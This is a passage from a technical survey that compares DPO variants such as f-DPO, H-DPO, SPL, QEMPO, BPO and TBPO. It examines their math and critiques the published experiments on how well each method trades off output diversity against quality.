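$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u^+)-\beta f'(u^-)\big)\big]$$

For reverse KL, *f*′(*u*) is log *u* + 1, which gives ordinary DPO. For forward KL, it is −1/*u*. The α-divergences, with *f*′(*u*) = (1 − *u*^(−α))/α, lie between the two, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence has *f*′(*u*) = log(2*u*/(1 + *u*)). The derivation fails for some other divergences, such as chi-squared, because their optimum can give a bad answer a probability of exactly zero. That answer then has an extra term that doesn't cancel.

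Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with each divergence and sampled 25 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. The table's second column shows the result of each formula for the earlier case in which 60% of people prefer A to B, the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and beta is 0.1. The other columns are measurements.

| Divergence | B's share at the optimum | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
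|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 1.7% | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.6% | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 4.6% | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 6.6% | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 8.4% | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 11% | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Accuracy falls as diversity rises, and Wang and colleagues conclude that developers can trade one for the other by choosing the divergence. But the accuracies are rough. All six are multiples of 1/256, so the test probably used only 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL beat Jensen-Shannon by a single pair, and the margin of error is about six points, which makes forward KL hard to distinguish from guessing.

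The table can't show whether changing the divergence works better than raising the temperature. Accuracy here is presumably the share of held-out pairs in which the model's implicit reward is higher for the preferred answer. This doesn't depend on sampling, so raising the temperature can't lower it. With reverse KL, distinct-2 rises from 0.151 at a temperature of 1 to 0.657 at 1.4, while switching to forward KL raises it only to 0.210. Reverse KL at some temperature between 1 and 1.4 would therefore match forward KL's variety and keep the 67% accuracy. But accuracy doesn't measure whether the text would still be good.

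GPT-4's judgements of the models' actual answers differed somewhat from the accuracy results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, it preferred the Jensen-Shannon model to the reverse KL model, although the two were nearly equal in accuracy. It also preferred Jensen-Shannon to the α-divergences, and slightly preferred the α-divergences to forward KL. But Wang and colleagues sampled those answers at a temperature of 0.7 and measured diversity at 0.6, 1 and 1.4, so the two sets of results don't form a curve of answer quality against diversity.

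Changing the divergence can also affect stability. When Wang and colleagues added a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty to PPO's reward, training became unstable. If an answer is 100 times less likely under the trained model than under the reference model, the reverse KL term changes its reward by 4.6β, the Jensen-Shannon term by 64β and the forward KL term by 461β. Such large changes make it hard for PPO to estimate the expected score. Moving the penalty from the reward to a separate loss term helped, and f-DPO avoids the problem because it doesn't estimate the expected score.

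### A divergence meant to prevent displacement

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that *f* doesn't need to be convex. When *f*′ has a limit as *u* approaches zero, the derivation works if and only if that limit is minus infinity.

Pipano and colleagues also propose a test for likelihood displacement. The DPO loss contains only answers from the dataset, so it is equally consistent with an objective whose penalty covers only those answers. Under that objective, both answers in a pair end up with at most 1/*e* (37%) of their reference probability if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. The limit is 1/*e* because *u* log *u* has its minimum at *u* = 1/*e*. They therefore recommend functions whose minimum is at *u* = 1 or above.

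The result of this test depends on how *f* is written. Adding a multiple of *u* − 1 to *f* moves its minimum without changing the full divergence or the loss. The divergence stays the same because both sets of probabilities sum to one, and the loss stays the same because the added constant in *f*′ cancels. The function *u* log *u* − *u* + 1 has its minimum at 1 and gives exactly the ordinary DPO loss, so DPO passes the test when written this way.

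Their new loss, SquaredPO, may still help for a more direct reason. It uses *f*(*u*) = ½(log *u*)², so *f*′(*u*) is (log *u*)/*u*. An answer that falls to a tenth of its reference probability gets an implicit reward of −23β, compared with −2.3β under DPO. Losing probability on the chosen answer therefore lowers its reward sharply, and a modest fall in the rejected answer's probability is enough to fit the preference. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs and report less displacement than with DPO, more resistance to over-optimization and competitive benchmark results. They didn't measure diversity, but the loss might well preserve some. In the 60/40 example, B would keep 16%.

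### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

The KL penalty combines two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-H(\pi)+H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

*H*(π) is the entropy of the model's answers. *H*(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is the average of −log π_ref over those answers, and it is high when the model writes things that the reference model finds unlikely. In RLHF, beta weights both, so a developer can't reward variety more without also tying the model more closely to the reference. Giving the entropy an additional factor τ separates the two:

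$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)]+\tau\beta\,H(\pi)-\beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The same steps as before lead to the optimum and the loss:

$$\pi_\tau(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1/\tau}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau\beta}\Big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\tau\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

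When τ is 1, the loss is the same as DPO. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) call this loss H-DPO in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* and write τ as α. Slocum and colleagues call it Soft Preference Learning (SPL) and write the whole entropy weight τβ as α, so τ is their α/β. Omura and colleagues mostly recommend values of τ slightly below 1, and Slocum and colleagues values above 1.

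The optimum π_τ is the ordinary optimum with every answer's probability raised to the power 1/τ and rescaled, so Slocum and colleagues call τ a global temperature. In the 60/40 example with a beta of 0.1, A gets 99.4% of the probability at a τ of 0.8, 98% at 1, 88% at 2, and 60% at 10, where its probability equals A's share of the votes.

DPO with a beta of 0.2 also gives A a probability of 88%. When the reference model makes A and B equally likely, only the product τβ matters, so raising τ has the same effect as raising beta. The effects differ when the reference model favors one of them. If it makes B nine times as likely as A, doubling τ gives A 72%, whereas doubling beta gives it 46%, because a higher τ weakens the reference model's tilt toward B and a higher beta leaves it unchanged. Since the effects of τ and beta overlap, a fair test of τ has to include a sweep of beta.

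Global temperature also differs from sampling temperature, which adjusts one token at a time. Slocum and colleagues point out that global temperature keeps all answers in the same order of probability, whereas sampling temperature can change the order. SPL models stay fairly coherent at high values of τ, even though a high global temperature should in theory make nonsense more common, as Xiao and colleagues' entropy bonus did before they restricted it. The models probably stay coherent because SPL, like DPO, never samples during training, so nothing in the loss directly rewards spreading probability over gibberish, and training probably ends far from the theoretical optimum.

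The loss also changes which pairs affect the model most at the start of training. In DPO, every pair begins with a margin of zero. With a τ of 2 and a beta of 0.1, a pair whose chosen answer is *e*⁵⁰ times less likely than the rejected one, perhaps only because it is longer, begins with a margin of −5 and gets almost the largest possible weight in the gradient. If the chosen answer is *e*⁵⁰ times more likely, the pair begins at +5 and gets almost no weight. A high τ therefore makes training concentrate on pairs in which people preferred the answer that was less likely under the reference model.

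### H-DPO

Omura and colleagues want a sharper model for two reasons. First, minimizing reverse KL doesn't always fit a single mode. They fitted one bell curve to a mixture of two and found that, when the two peaks were close, the best fit covered both and put much of its probability in the valley between them. Reducing τ to 0.6 made the curve fit only one peak. For a language model, the valley would correspond to answers that the reference model rarely gives. Second, users often get better results by sampling at temperatures below 1, and training a sharper model builds this sharpening into the objective.

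They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with a beta of 0.01 and three random seeds. These are the average scores and diversity measures:

| τ | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 59.9 | 0.98 | 0.391 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 60.9 | 1.11 | 0.364 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 60.2 | 1.22 | 0.339 |
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 | 0.326 |
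| 1.1 | – | – | – | 1.48 | 0.293 |
| 1.2 | – | – | – | 1.72 | 0.252 |

Diversity rises steadily with τ, as intended. The gains in score at τ = 0.9 and 0.95 are small, and the reported errors on GSM8K are about two points. In a second experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, setting τ to 0.9 raised the IFEval score by one point but lowered the GSM8K and HumanEval scores.

The table doesn't show a trade-off curve, because its scores were measured at temperatures of 0 or 0.1 and its diversity at a temperature of 1. Omura and colleagues did draw such a curve for MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, by varying the temperature for both DPO and H-DPO and plotting accuracy against entropy. At equal accuracy, models with a lower τ had *higher* entropy, because they reached that accuracy at higher temperatures. By the rule above, H-DPO moved this curve. But the result is weak evidence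 about useful variety, because each exam question has one correct answer and entropy also counts differences in wording.

They also compared H-DPO with DPO at one other beta, 0.009, chosen to give the same entropy weight as a τ of 0.9. It scored 25.1 on GSM8K and 26.4 on HumanEval, worse than either H-DPO or DPO at the original beta. A higher beta would have been more promising to test, since Slocum and colleagues used nearly the same training recipe for their mathematics experiments and report that raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1 substantially improved problem-solving. H-DPO's two-point gain may therefore be over a poorly tuned baseline.

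### Soft Preference Learning and a higher temperature

Slocum and colleagues made the most careful comparison with temperature. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with DPO and with SPL at values of τ from 1 to 11, then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 held-out prompts. They also sampled from the DPO model at temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and at higher temperatures combined with three sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens: top-k, top-p and min-p.

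They measured quality by win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical requests; by the score from a separate reward model; and by cross-entropy under the reference model. They measured diversity by embedding distance and by GPT-4o mini's ratings of logical disagreement and of variety in content. Pairing each quality measure with each diversity measure gives nine trade-off curves. SPL beat DPO with plain temperature on all nine and beat every sampling rule on six.

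In their example, a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, the names varied, but many stories degenerated into non-words and fragments of code. SPL with a τ of 2 also varied the names, and its stories were far more coherent. On 60 political statements, SPL at the same setting and DPO at a temperature of 1.4 produced a similar spread of opinions, but SPL was again more coherent.

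This is good evidence that SPL moves the curve relative to plain temperature. The evidence that it beats the better sampling rules is weaker, since SPL failed to beat all of them on three of the nine curves. Those rules also need almost no extra compute, whereas each new value of τ requires another training run. Slocum and colleagues kept beta at 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain DPO would get from a beta of 0.2 or 0.5. We can't settle this from theory, since a higher beta reduced diversity in Kirk and colleagues' PPO runs.

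A second experiment tested whether the added variety is useful. Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback, sampled up to 128 solutions to each mathematics problem and counted the problem as solved if any solution was correct. These are the percentages of problems solved with 128 attempts:

| Problems | DPO, temperature 1 | DPO, temperature 1.1 | DPO, temperature 1.2 | SPL, τ = 1.1 | SPL, τ = 1.2 |
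|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 21.7 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 21.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 62.0 | 67.0 |

On the hard GSM8K problems, SPL's best result is almost ten points above DPO's at a temperature of 1. At DPO's best temperature, the lead is four points, and on the hard MATH problems it is just over one point. The tests used 200 problems from each dataset, divided by difficulty, so if a third were hard, four points would be about three problems. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling to both methods, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hard MATH problems.

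Ordinary DPO did best on medium problems. With a single attempt, it solved 9.0% of the medium GSM8K problems, compared with 5.8% for SPL at a τ of 1.1. This helps explain the disagreement about τ. Variety helps when a problem is hard and the user can check many attempts, while a sharper model does better with few attempts. Omura and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval, where a τ of 1.1 gave the best results only with more than 100 attempts per problem.

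The two studies still conflict on how sharp the trained model should be. Omura and colleagues got their best MMLU-Pro curve by training a sharper model and raising the temperature, while Slocum and colleagues got their best chat curves by training a flatter model and leaving the temperature at 1. The difference may come from the task, the tenfold difference in beta or the diversity measure. Slocum and colleagues didn't try values of τ below 1, which would have tested Omura and colleagues' approach on open-ended answers.

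### Maximizing entropy under a quality constraint

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, reverse the roles of reward and penalty. Their method, QEMPO, seeks the most varied model that is at least as good as the RLHF optimum:

$$\max_\pi H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)]\ge R$$

Here *R* is the average reward of the RLHF optimum. That optimum meets the constraint itself, so the solution can't have less entropy than it. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(λ*r*), where λ depends on *R*, and leads to a loss without a reference model:

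$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QEMPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The guarantee holds only if λ has the value that satisfies the constraint. Pan and colleagues set 1/λ to 0.004 by hand, and nothing in this loss checks the average reward. This leaves the SPL loss with an entropy weight of 0.004 and no cross-entropy term. At the optimum, the 60/40 example would be even more lopsided than under DPO with a beta of 0.01, because the exponent on the votes would be 250 instead of 100.

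A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the KL divergence from the reference model. Collecting the terms of its loss gives exactly the SPL loss, although Pan and colleagues describe its objective as distinct from SPL's. Their main settings correspond to a beta of 0.01 and a τ of 1.4.

They trained four instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback. In the table, the first number is the average of lexical, semantic and syntactic diversity over 16 answers per MT-Bench question, and the second is GPT-4o's quality score out of 10. The DPO baseline, which they label RLHF, has a beta of 0.01.

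| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 / 6.00 | 41.3 / 5.32 | 37.3 / 7.78 | 39.5 / 7.67 |
| DPO | 40.4 / 6.30 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 38.0 / 7.80 |
| SPL | 42.7 / 6.29 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 37.2 / 6.71 |
| QEMPO | 42.9 / 6.54 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 39.2 / 7.84 |
| QEMPO-KL | 42.5 / 6.43 | 44.1 / 5.55 | 38.3 / 7.96 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

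QEMPO was more diverse than DPO on all four models and scored at least as well on quality, although the quality gains on the two larger models are within the noise. QEMPO-KL lost quality on both Llama models. On Llama 3.1 8B, SPL did much worse than QEMPO-KL on both diversity and quality. Pan and colleagues blame SPL's separate treatment of entropy and cross-entropy, but QEMPO-KL has the same loss and so separates them too. The gap must therefore come from the two methods' settings or from chance.

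For the smallest Qwen model, Pan and colleagues also tried five entropy weights between 0.001 and 0.01. Diversity ranged from 41.7 to 43.6 and quality from 6.30 to 6.54, so every setting gave more diverse output than DPO's single result, with no loss of quality. These results are encouraging, but the main table uses the weight with the best quality score, while they ran DPO with only one beta and no temperature sweep. That beta, 0.01, is also the value that Slocum and colleagues found much worse than 0.1 for problem-solving. QEMPO may well improve the tradeoff between quality and diversity, but a single DPO result isn't enough to tell.

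Pan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B online on mathematics, with the model generating its own solutions. At first, entropy rose too far and the reward dropped sharply, because wrong answers received no reward and the model could still lower its loss by becoming more random. They fixed this by encouraging entropy only on correct solutions. The resulting models did about as well as the RLHF baseline with one attempt and better with many, especially on the harder test sets.

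## Token-level methods and their claims

DPO and the variants described so far compare whole answers, although a judge may prefer one answer because of a single phrase. Let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ be the ratios of each token's probability to its reference probability in the chosen and the rejected answer. The margin inside the DPO loss is then a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\sum_{t}\log\rho_t^+-\beta\sum_{t}\log\rho_t^-$$

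Every token in an answer has the same weight. If a rejected answer of 200 tokens contains one wrong date, training penalizes each of the other tokens as strongly as those in the date. Token-level methods try to control how strongly training affects each token.

DPO may need less help than this suggests. Harmless tokens appear in chosen answers about as often as in rejected ones, so over many pairs the pushes on them should largely cancel. *From r to Q* (2024) illustrates this with a summary edited to name a more senior job and a higher salary than the original post. The paper computes each token's log-ratio under a DPO-trained model, and the wrong tokens stand out from the rest. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can learn which tokens matter from labels on whole answers.

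### TDPO and TIS-DPO

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that a model trained with DPO drifts from the reference faster on rejected answers than on chosen ones. Their method, TDPO, adds up the forward KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions along an answer:

$$K(y)=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

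It then subtracts αβ[*K*(*y*⁻) − *K*(*y*⁺)] from the DPO margin, so drifting along the rejected answer raises the loss. In the better of two versions, α is 0.5 and training treats *K*(*y*⁺) as a constant, because otherwise drifting along the chosen answer would lower the loss.

On HH-RLHF with Pythia 2.8B, this version of TDPO had an accuracy of 67.3% and an entropy of 4.92, compared with 59.4% and 3.20 for DPO. But Wang and colleagues had measured an accuracy of 67.2% for DPO with the same base model and dataset. Unless the two teams calculated accuracy differently, TDPO's accuracy gain is over a weak DPO baseline. In a later comparison in *TGDPO* (2025), TDPO scored very close to DPO on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

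*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) weights each token by its value, estimated from two contrasting models, one biased towards good answers (π⁺) and one towards bad ones (π⁻). The most effective pair came from running DPO once with the normal labels and once with the labels swapped. To get the weight, the method computes log(π⁺/π⁻), limits it to between −0.5 and 1.5, reverses its sign if the answer was rejected, and takes the exponential. Weights therefore range from 0.61 to 4.5 in chosen answers and from 0.22 to 1.6 in rejected ones.

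With Llama 2 7B trained on HH-RLHF, the share of safe replies to harmful requests rose from 56.7% under DPO to 92.6%. In an ablation on another safety dataset, safety was 97% with estimated weights, 75% with equal weights and 21% with random ones. Equal weights are the fairer comparison for judging how much the estimated weights matter, because the random weights ranged from −0.5 to 1.5. If they were spread evenly, a quarter were negative and pushed tokens in the wrong direction.

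The main experiments with TIS-DPO covered safety, helpfulness and summary quality but not output diversity. In the later UltraFeedback test, TIS-DPO had the lowest entropy of all the methods. It also requires more computation because of the two extra models. *PORT* (2026) criticizes this added computation and instead estimates token quality from the model's scores within each training batch.

### Preference learning as ratio matching

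The next method, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), still compares whole answers, but TBPO builds on it. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, start from the odds that people prefer the rejected answer to the chosen one, and from the corresponding odds implied by the model:

$$R_{\text{data}}=\frac{P(y^-\succ y^+)}{P(y^+\succ y^-)},\qquad R_\theta=\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]^{\beta}$$

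Training should make *R*_θ equal to *R*_data. Statisticians call this density-ratio estimation and have many ways to measure the mismatch. Any strictly convex function *h* provides one, the Bregman divergence, which is the gap at *R*_data between *h* and its tangent at *R*_θ.

Nobody knows *R*_data for a given pair. But in the average over the data, multiplying by *R*_data has the same effect as swapping the two answers, which turns *R*_θ into 1/*R*_θ. The unknown ratio drops out, leaving

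$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta-h(R_\theta)-h'(1/R_\theta)\big]$$

One choice of *h* gives DPO's loss, log(1 + *R*_θ). Kim and colleagues recommend a family of choices of *h* with a parameter λ. At λ = 0, the loss is (*R*_θ + log *R*_θ)/4.

Unlike f-DPO, all these losses have the same optimum as DPO, so in the earlier 60/40 example A still ends up with 98% at a beta of 0.1. Any variety BPO preserves must therefore come from the path training takes or the point where it stops.

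The losses differ in how hard they push on each pair. At the start of training, the push is 0.5 for every pair under both DPO and the λ family. Once a pair's margin reaches 3, the push is 0.05 under DPO, 0.26 at λ = 0 and 9.2 at λ = 1.2. High values of λ therefore concentrate training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. To keep such runs stable, Kim and colleagues stopped *R*_θ from falling below 0.01. If they did this in the usual way, a pair no longer affects training once its margin reaches 4.6, and this cutoff may itself preserve some output diversity.

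They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 judge the answers:

| Method | Win rate against the dataset's preferred reply | Win rate against the supervised model | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 33.5% | – | 3.51 | 0.096 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 | 0.145 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.35 | 0.088 |
| BPO, λ = 1.2 | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.01 | 0.132 |

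BPO beat DPO on every measure and recovered about 30% of the entropy DPO had lost. But the test used only 100 prompts, each judged twice with the order of the answers reversed, so each win rate could be off by seven to ten points. BPO's λ of 1.2 was also the best of eight values, whereas DPO had a single setting. A pair of runs at λ = 0 gives an idea of the noise, since dividing the loss by four raised the win rate from 48.5% to 53.5% even though the optimizer largely cancels such constant factors.

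The gain was larger on TL;DR, where BPO won 61% of comparisons with the preferred summaries and DPO won 47%. Entropy rose from 0.276 to 0.318 at a temperature of 0.25. Applying BPO to SimPO, another DPO variant, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 55.9%, but that experiment did not measure diversity.

### From answers to next tokens

Nguyen and colleagues carry ratio matching down to single tokens in TBPO (token-level Bregman preference optimization). Let *s* be the prompt plus the answer so far, and let *Q*(*s*, *z*) be the expected reward if the next token is *z* and the reference model then finishes the answer. With a KL penalty at each token, the best next-token distribution has the familiar form

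$$\pi^*(z\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,z)/\beta\big)$$

TBPO assumes that preferences between tokens follow a Bradley-Terry model too. At position *t*, the chosen answer has reached the prefix *s*⁺ and the rejected one *s*⁻, and the probability that the chosen answer's next token is preferred is

$$P(y_t^+\succ y_t^-)=\sigma\big(Q(s^+,y_t^+)-Q(s^-,y_t^-)\big)$$

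In DPO, both answers follow the same prompt, so *Z* cancels. Here the tokens usually follow different prefixes, and the two values of *Z* remain. *Se-DPO* (2026) describes the same obstacle for methods that vary beta between tokens. TBPO keeps the leftover ratio as a correction, *w*. With ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ again standing for the token ratios, the model's odds at position *t* are

$$R_t=\left(\frac{\rho_t^-}{\rho_t^+}\,w_t\right)^{\beta},\qquad w_t=\frac{Z(s^-)}{Z(s^+)}$$

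If the chosen answer is already better than the rejected one before position *t*, *Z*(*s*⁺) is larger and *w* is below 1. The prefixes then account for part of the preference, so less of it is attributed to the next token.

The loss applies the BPO formula at each position and averages. With the published setting of λ = 0, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{R_t+\log R_t}{4}\right]$$

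where *T* is the length of the shorter answer. Anything beyond that point in the longer answer is ignored.

The two variants differ in how they score tokens and estimate *w*. TBPO-Q uses *Q* and trains a small network, attached to the language model's last layer, to predict log *Z*. The network's training signal does not flow back into the language model. TBPO-A uses the advantage, which is *Q* minus its average over the tokens that the reference model might generate next. Subtracting the average removes *Z* but leaves the forward KL divergence at each prefix, the same quantity that TDPO sums. TBPO-A estimates this divergence from single tokens.

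### Does a preference for an answer apply to every token?

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and each word or punctuation mark is one token. TBPO compares the answers column by column:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | The | capital | is | Canberra | . | | |
| Rejected | It | is | Sydney | , | of | course | . |

The comparison never pairs "Canberra" with "Sydney". The first column pairs "The" with "It", and there is no reason to prefer either, since both could begin a correct answer. In the fourth, "Canberra" is paired with a comma. This pairing makes some sense under TBPO-Q, because any token in an answer that has already named Sydney has a low expected reward, but it makes less sense under TBPO-A, because a comma that changes nothing has an advantage near zero.

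A related mathematical problem is that TBPO multiplies the token probabilities. TDPO adds up the token differences, so one token with a large difference can make an answer strongly preferred. Suppose that four of five positions are neutral and the fifth has a score difference of 3. The sum gives the better answer a 95% chance of being preferred. The product gives the better answer 6% and the worse answer 0.3%. The remaining 94% covers cases in which each answer wins at some positions, which a single label on the whole answer can't represent.

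Nguyen and colleagues reply that TBPO uses the label to compare longer and longer beginnings of the two answers, rather than simply copying it to every token. They say this encourages good partial reasoning early on. The correction keeps the loss from assigning the whole preference to one token. They call the method a surrogate derived from whole-answer preferences and do not assume that better local choices are always enough.

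The correction can absorb some of the mismatch, but the loss still treats the chosen answer's token as the winner at every position. If 60% of people prefer A to B, all of A's tokens win in 60% of the labelled pairs, and all of B's tokens win in the other 40%. The loss for these two answers is therefore lowest when *R* is 2/3 at every position, whereas DPO's loss is lowest when the ratio for the whole answer is 2/3. With a beta of 0.1 and no correction, DPO's optimum multiplies the reference odds of A over B by 58. TBPO's would multiply them by 58 for each position where the answers differ, or by about 600 million over five positions.

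This conflicts with the theorem that minimizing the loss recovers the best token-level model. Like BPO's proof, the theorem's proof swaps the two answers inside an average. But after the first token, that average gives more weight to pairs whose earlier tokens already favour the chosen answer, so swapping the answers changes the average.

TBPO may still work well in practice. A single pass through the data probably leaves the model far from the optimum, and arbitrary comparisons such as "The" against "It" should average out over many pairs, as they do in DPO. But the theory gives no reason to expect TBPO to produce more diverse outputs than DPO, so the case for TBPO depends on the experiments.

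### Tests of alignment quality

Nguyen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on versions of UltraFeedback. The table shows Llama's average scores on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and its raw win rates against the dataset's preferred replies on 200 HH-RLHF prompts.

| Method | Six benchmarks | HH, judged by DeepSeek-V3 | HH, judged by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 63.8 | 86.5% | 91.5% |
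| DPO | 66.2 | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| TDPO | 67.9 | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| TIS-DPO | 66.8 | 88.0% | 92.3% |
| TBPO-Q | 70.4 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| TBPO-A | 70.5 | 96.0% | 98.0% |

Both TBPO variants outperformed the other methods in every column. The HH test leaves little room for improvement, because even the supervised model beat the dataset's replies about nine times out of ten. TBPO also led after a correction for length, and its answers were shorter than those of the other methods. On MT-Bench, TBPO-Q had win rates of 73–77% against DPO, 70–72% against TIS-DPO and 66–68% against TDPO, depending on the judge.

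The models also summarized 200 TL;DR posts without training on that dataset. TBPO again had the highest length-controlled win rates with both judges, and its summaries were the shortest. This is reasonable evidence that the gains carry over to another task, although a general tendency to write briefly would help in summarization even if the model were no better at choosing what to include.

BPO did worse than DPO on the six benchmarks with both base models, and in the diversity test its outputs lost variety much as DPO's did. Nguyen and colleagues had to write their own version of BPO because its developers had not released their code, so the poor results may partly reflect the reimplementation.

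TBPO is moderately slower to train than DPO. Training took 2 hours 38 minutes for TBPO-A and 2 hours 52 minutes for TBPO-Q, compared with 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO and 5 hours 40 minutes for TIS-DPO.

### What the abstract claims

According to the abstract published by the ICML conference, TBPO "improves alignment quality and training stability and increases output diversity" across instruction following, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summarization. Nguyen and colleagues tested only part of this:

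| Task | Alignment quality | Output diversity | Training stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | MT-Bench win rates | 100 UltraFeedback prompts | Indirect evidence only |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Win rates on 200 HH prompts | Not measured | Not measured |
| Summarization | Win rates on 200 TL;DR posts | Not measured | Not measured |

The results support the claim about quality on all three tasks, but support the claim about diversity on only one, where the models answered each prompt five times. TBPO had higher entropy and distinct-1 than DPO, with a favourable self-BLEU. Length may explain part of the rise in distinct-1, since TBPO's answers were shorter on HH and TL;DR. This objection applies less to entropy and self-BLEU, but five rewordings of one idea could score well on both. The comparison also includes only one setting per method, so it is unclear whether DPO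 at a higher temperature would match TBPO.

The evidence for stability is weaker still. The experiments address only one of the kinds of stability distinguished earlier, tolerance of mislabelled pairs. They include no training curves or repeated seeds, and the error margins on the benchmark scores reflect the choice of test questions rather than differences between runs.

To test the effect of mislabelled pairs, Nguyen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10% of the training data. TBPO-Q's average on the six benchmarks fell from 70.4 to 67.5 and TBPO-A's from 70.5 to 67.6, so each lost more than 40% of its gain over the supervised model. Both still scored higher than DPO and slightly lower than TDPO when those two methods were trained on clean labels. No other method was trained on the swapped labels, so the test can't show whether TBPO is less affected by labelling errors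 than other methods are.

The second piece of evidence is an ablation that removes the correction by fixing *w* at 1. The average fell by about two points to 68.4, and TBPO still slightly outperformed TDPO. This shows that the correction improves the final model, but not that it makes training more stable.

Log-probabilities recorded during training would be especially informative, because TBPO's loss lacks DPO's mechanism for easing off a pair once the model has learned the preference. Suppose a pair of 200-token answers has a total log-probability gap of 50 over the reference, spread evenly, so that each position contributes 0.25. With a beta of 0.1, DPO's gradient weight for this pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. TBPO applies beta to each position separately, so without the correction its weight is still 0.49. It keeps lowering the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens long after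 the model has learned the preference, which is when squeezing occurs.

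## Rewarding or selecting varied answers

Unlike the methods described so far, a more direct approach measures, during training, how much answers differ from one another. It includes this measure in the reward or uses it to choose the pairs for DPO. The model may learn to raise the diversity score without giving more useful answers, just as it can learn to exploit a reward model. Testing the model with the same measure, or a similar one, won't reveal this problem.

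### A bonus for surprising tokens

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a novelty bonus to PPO. The idea comes from older work in reinforcement learning, in which programs earn extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. For each token in an answer, the training program works out the bonus as follows:

1. It takes the reference model's internal vector for the text before the token and the vector for the text including it. A small network encodes both.
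2. A second small network receives the first encoded vector and the token's embedding, and predicts the second encoded vector.
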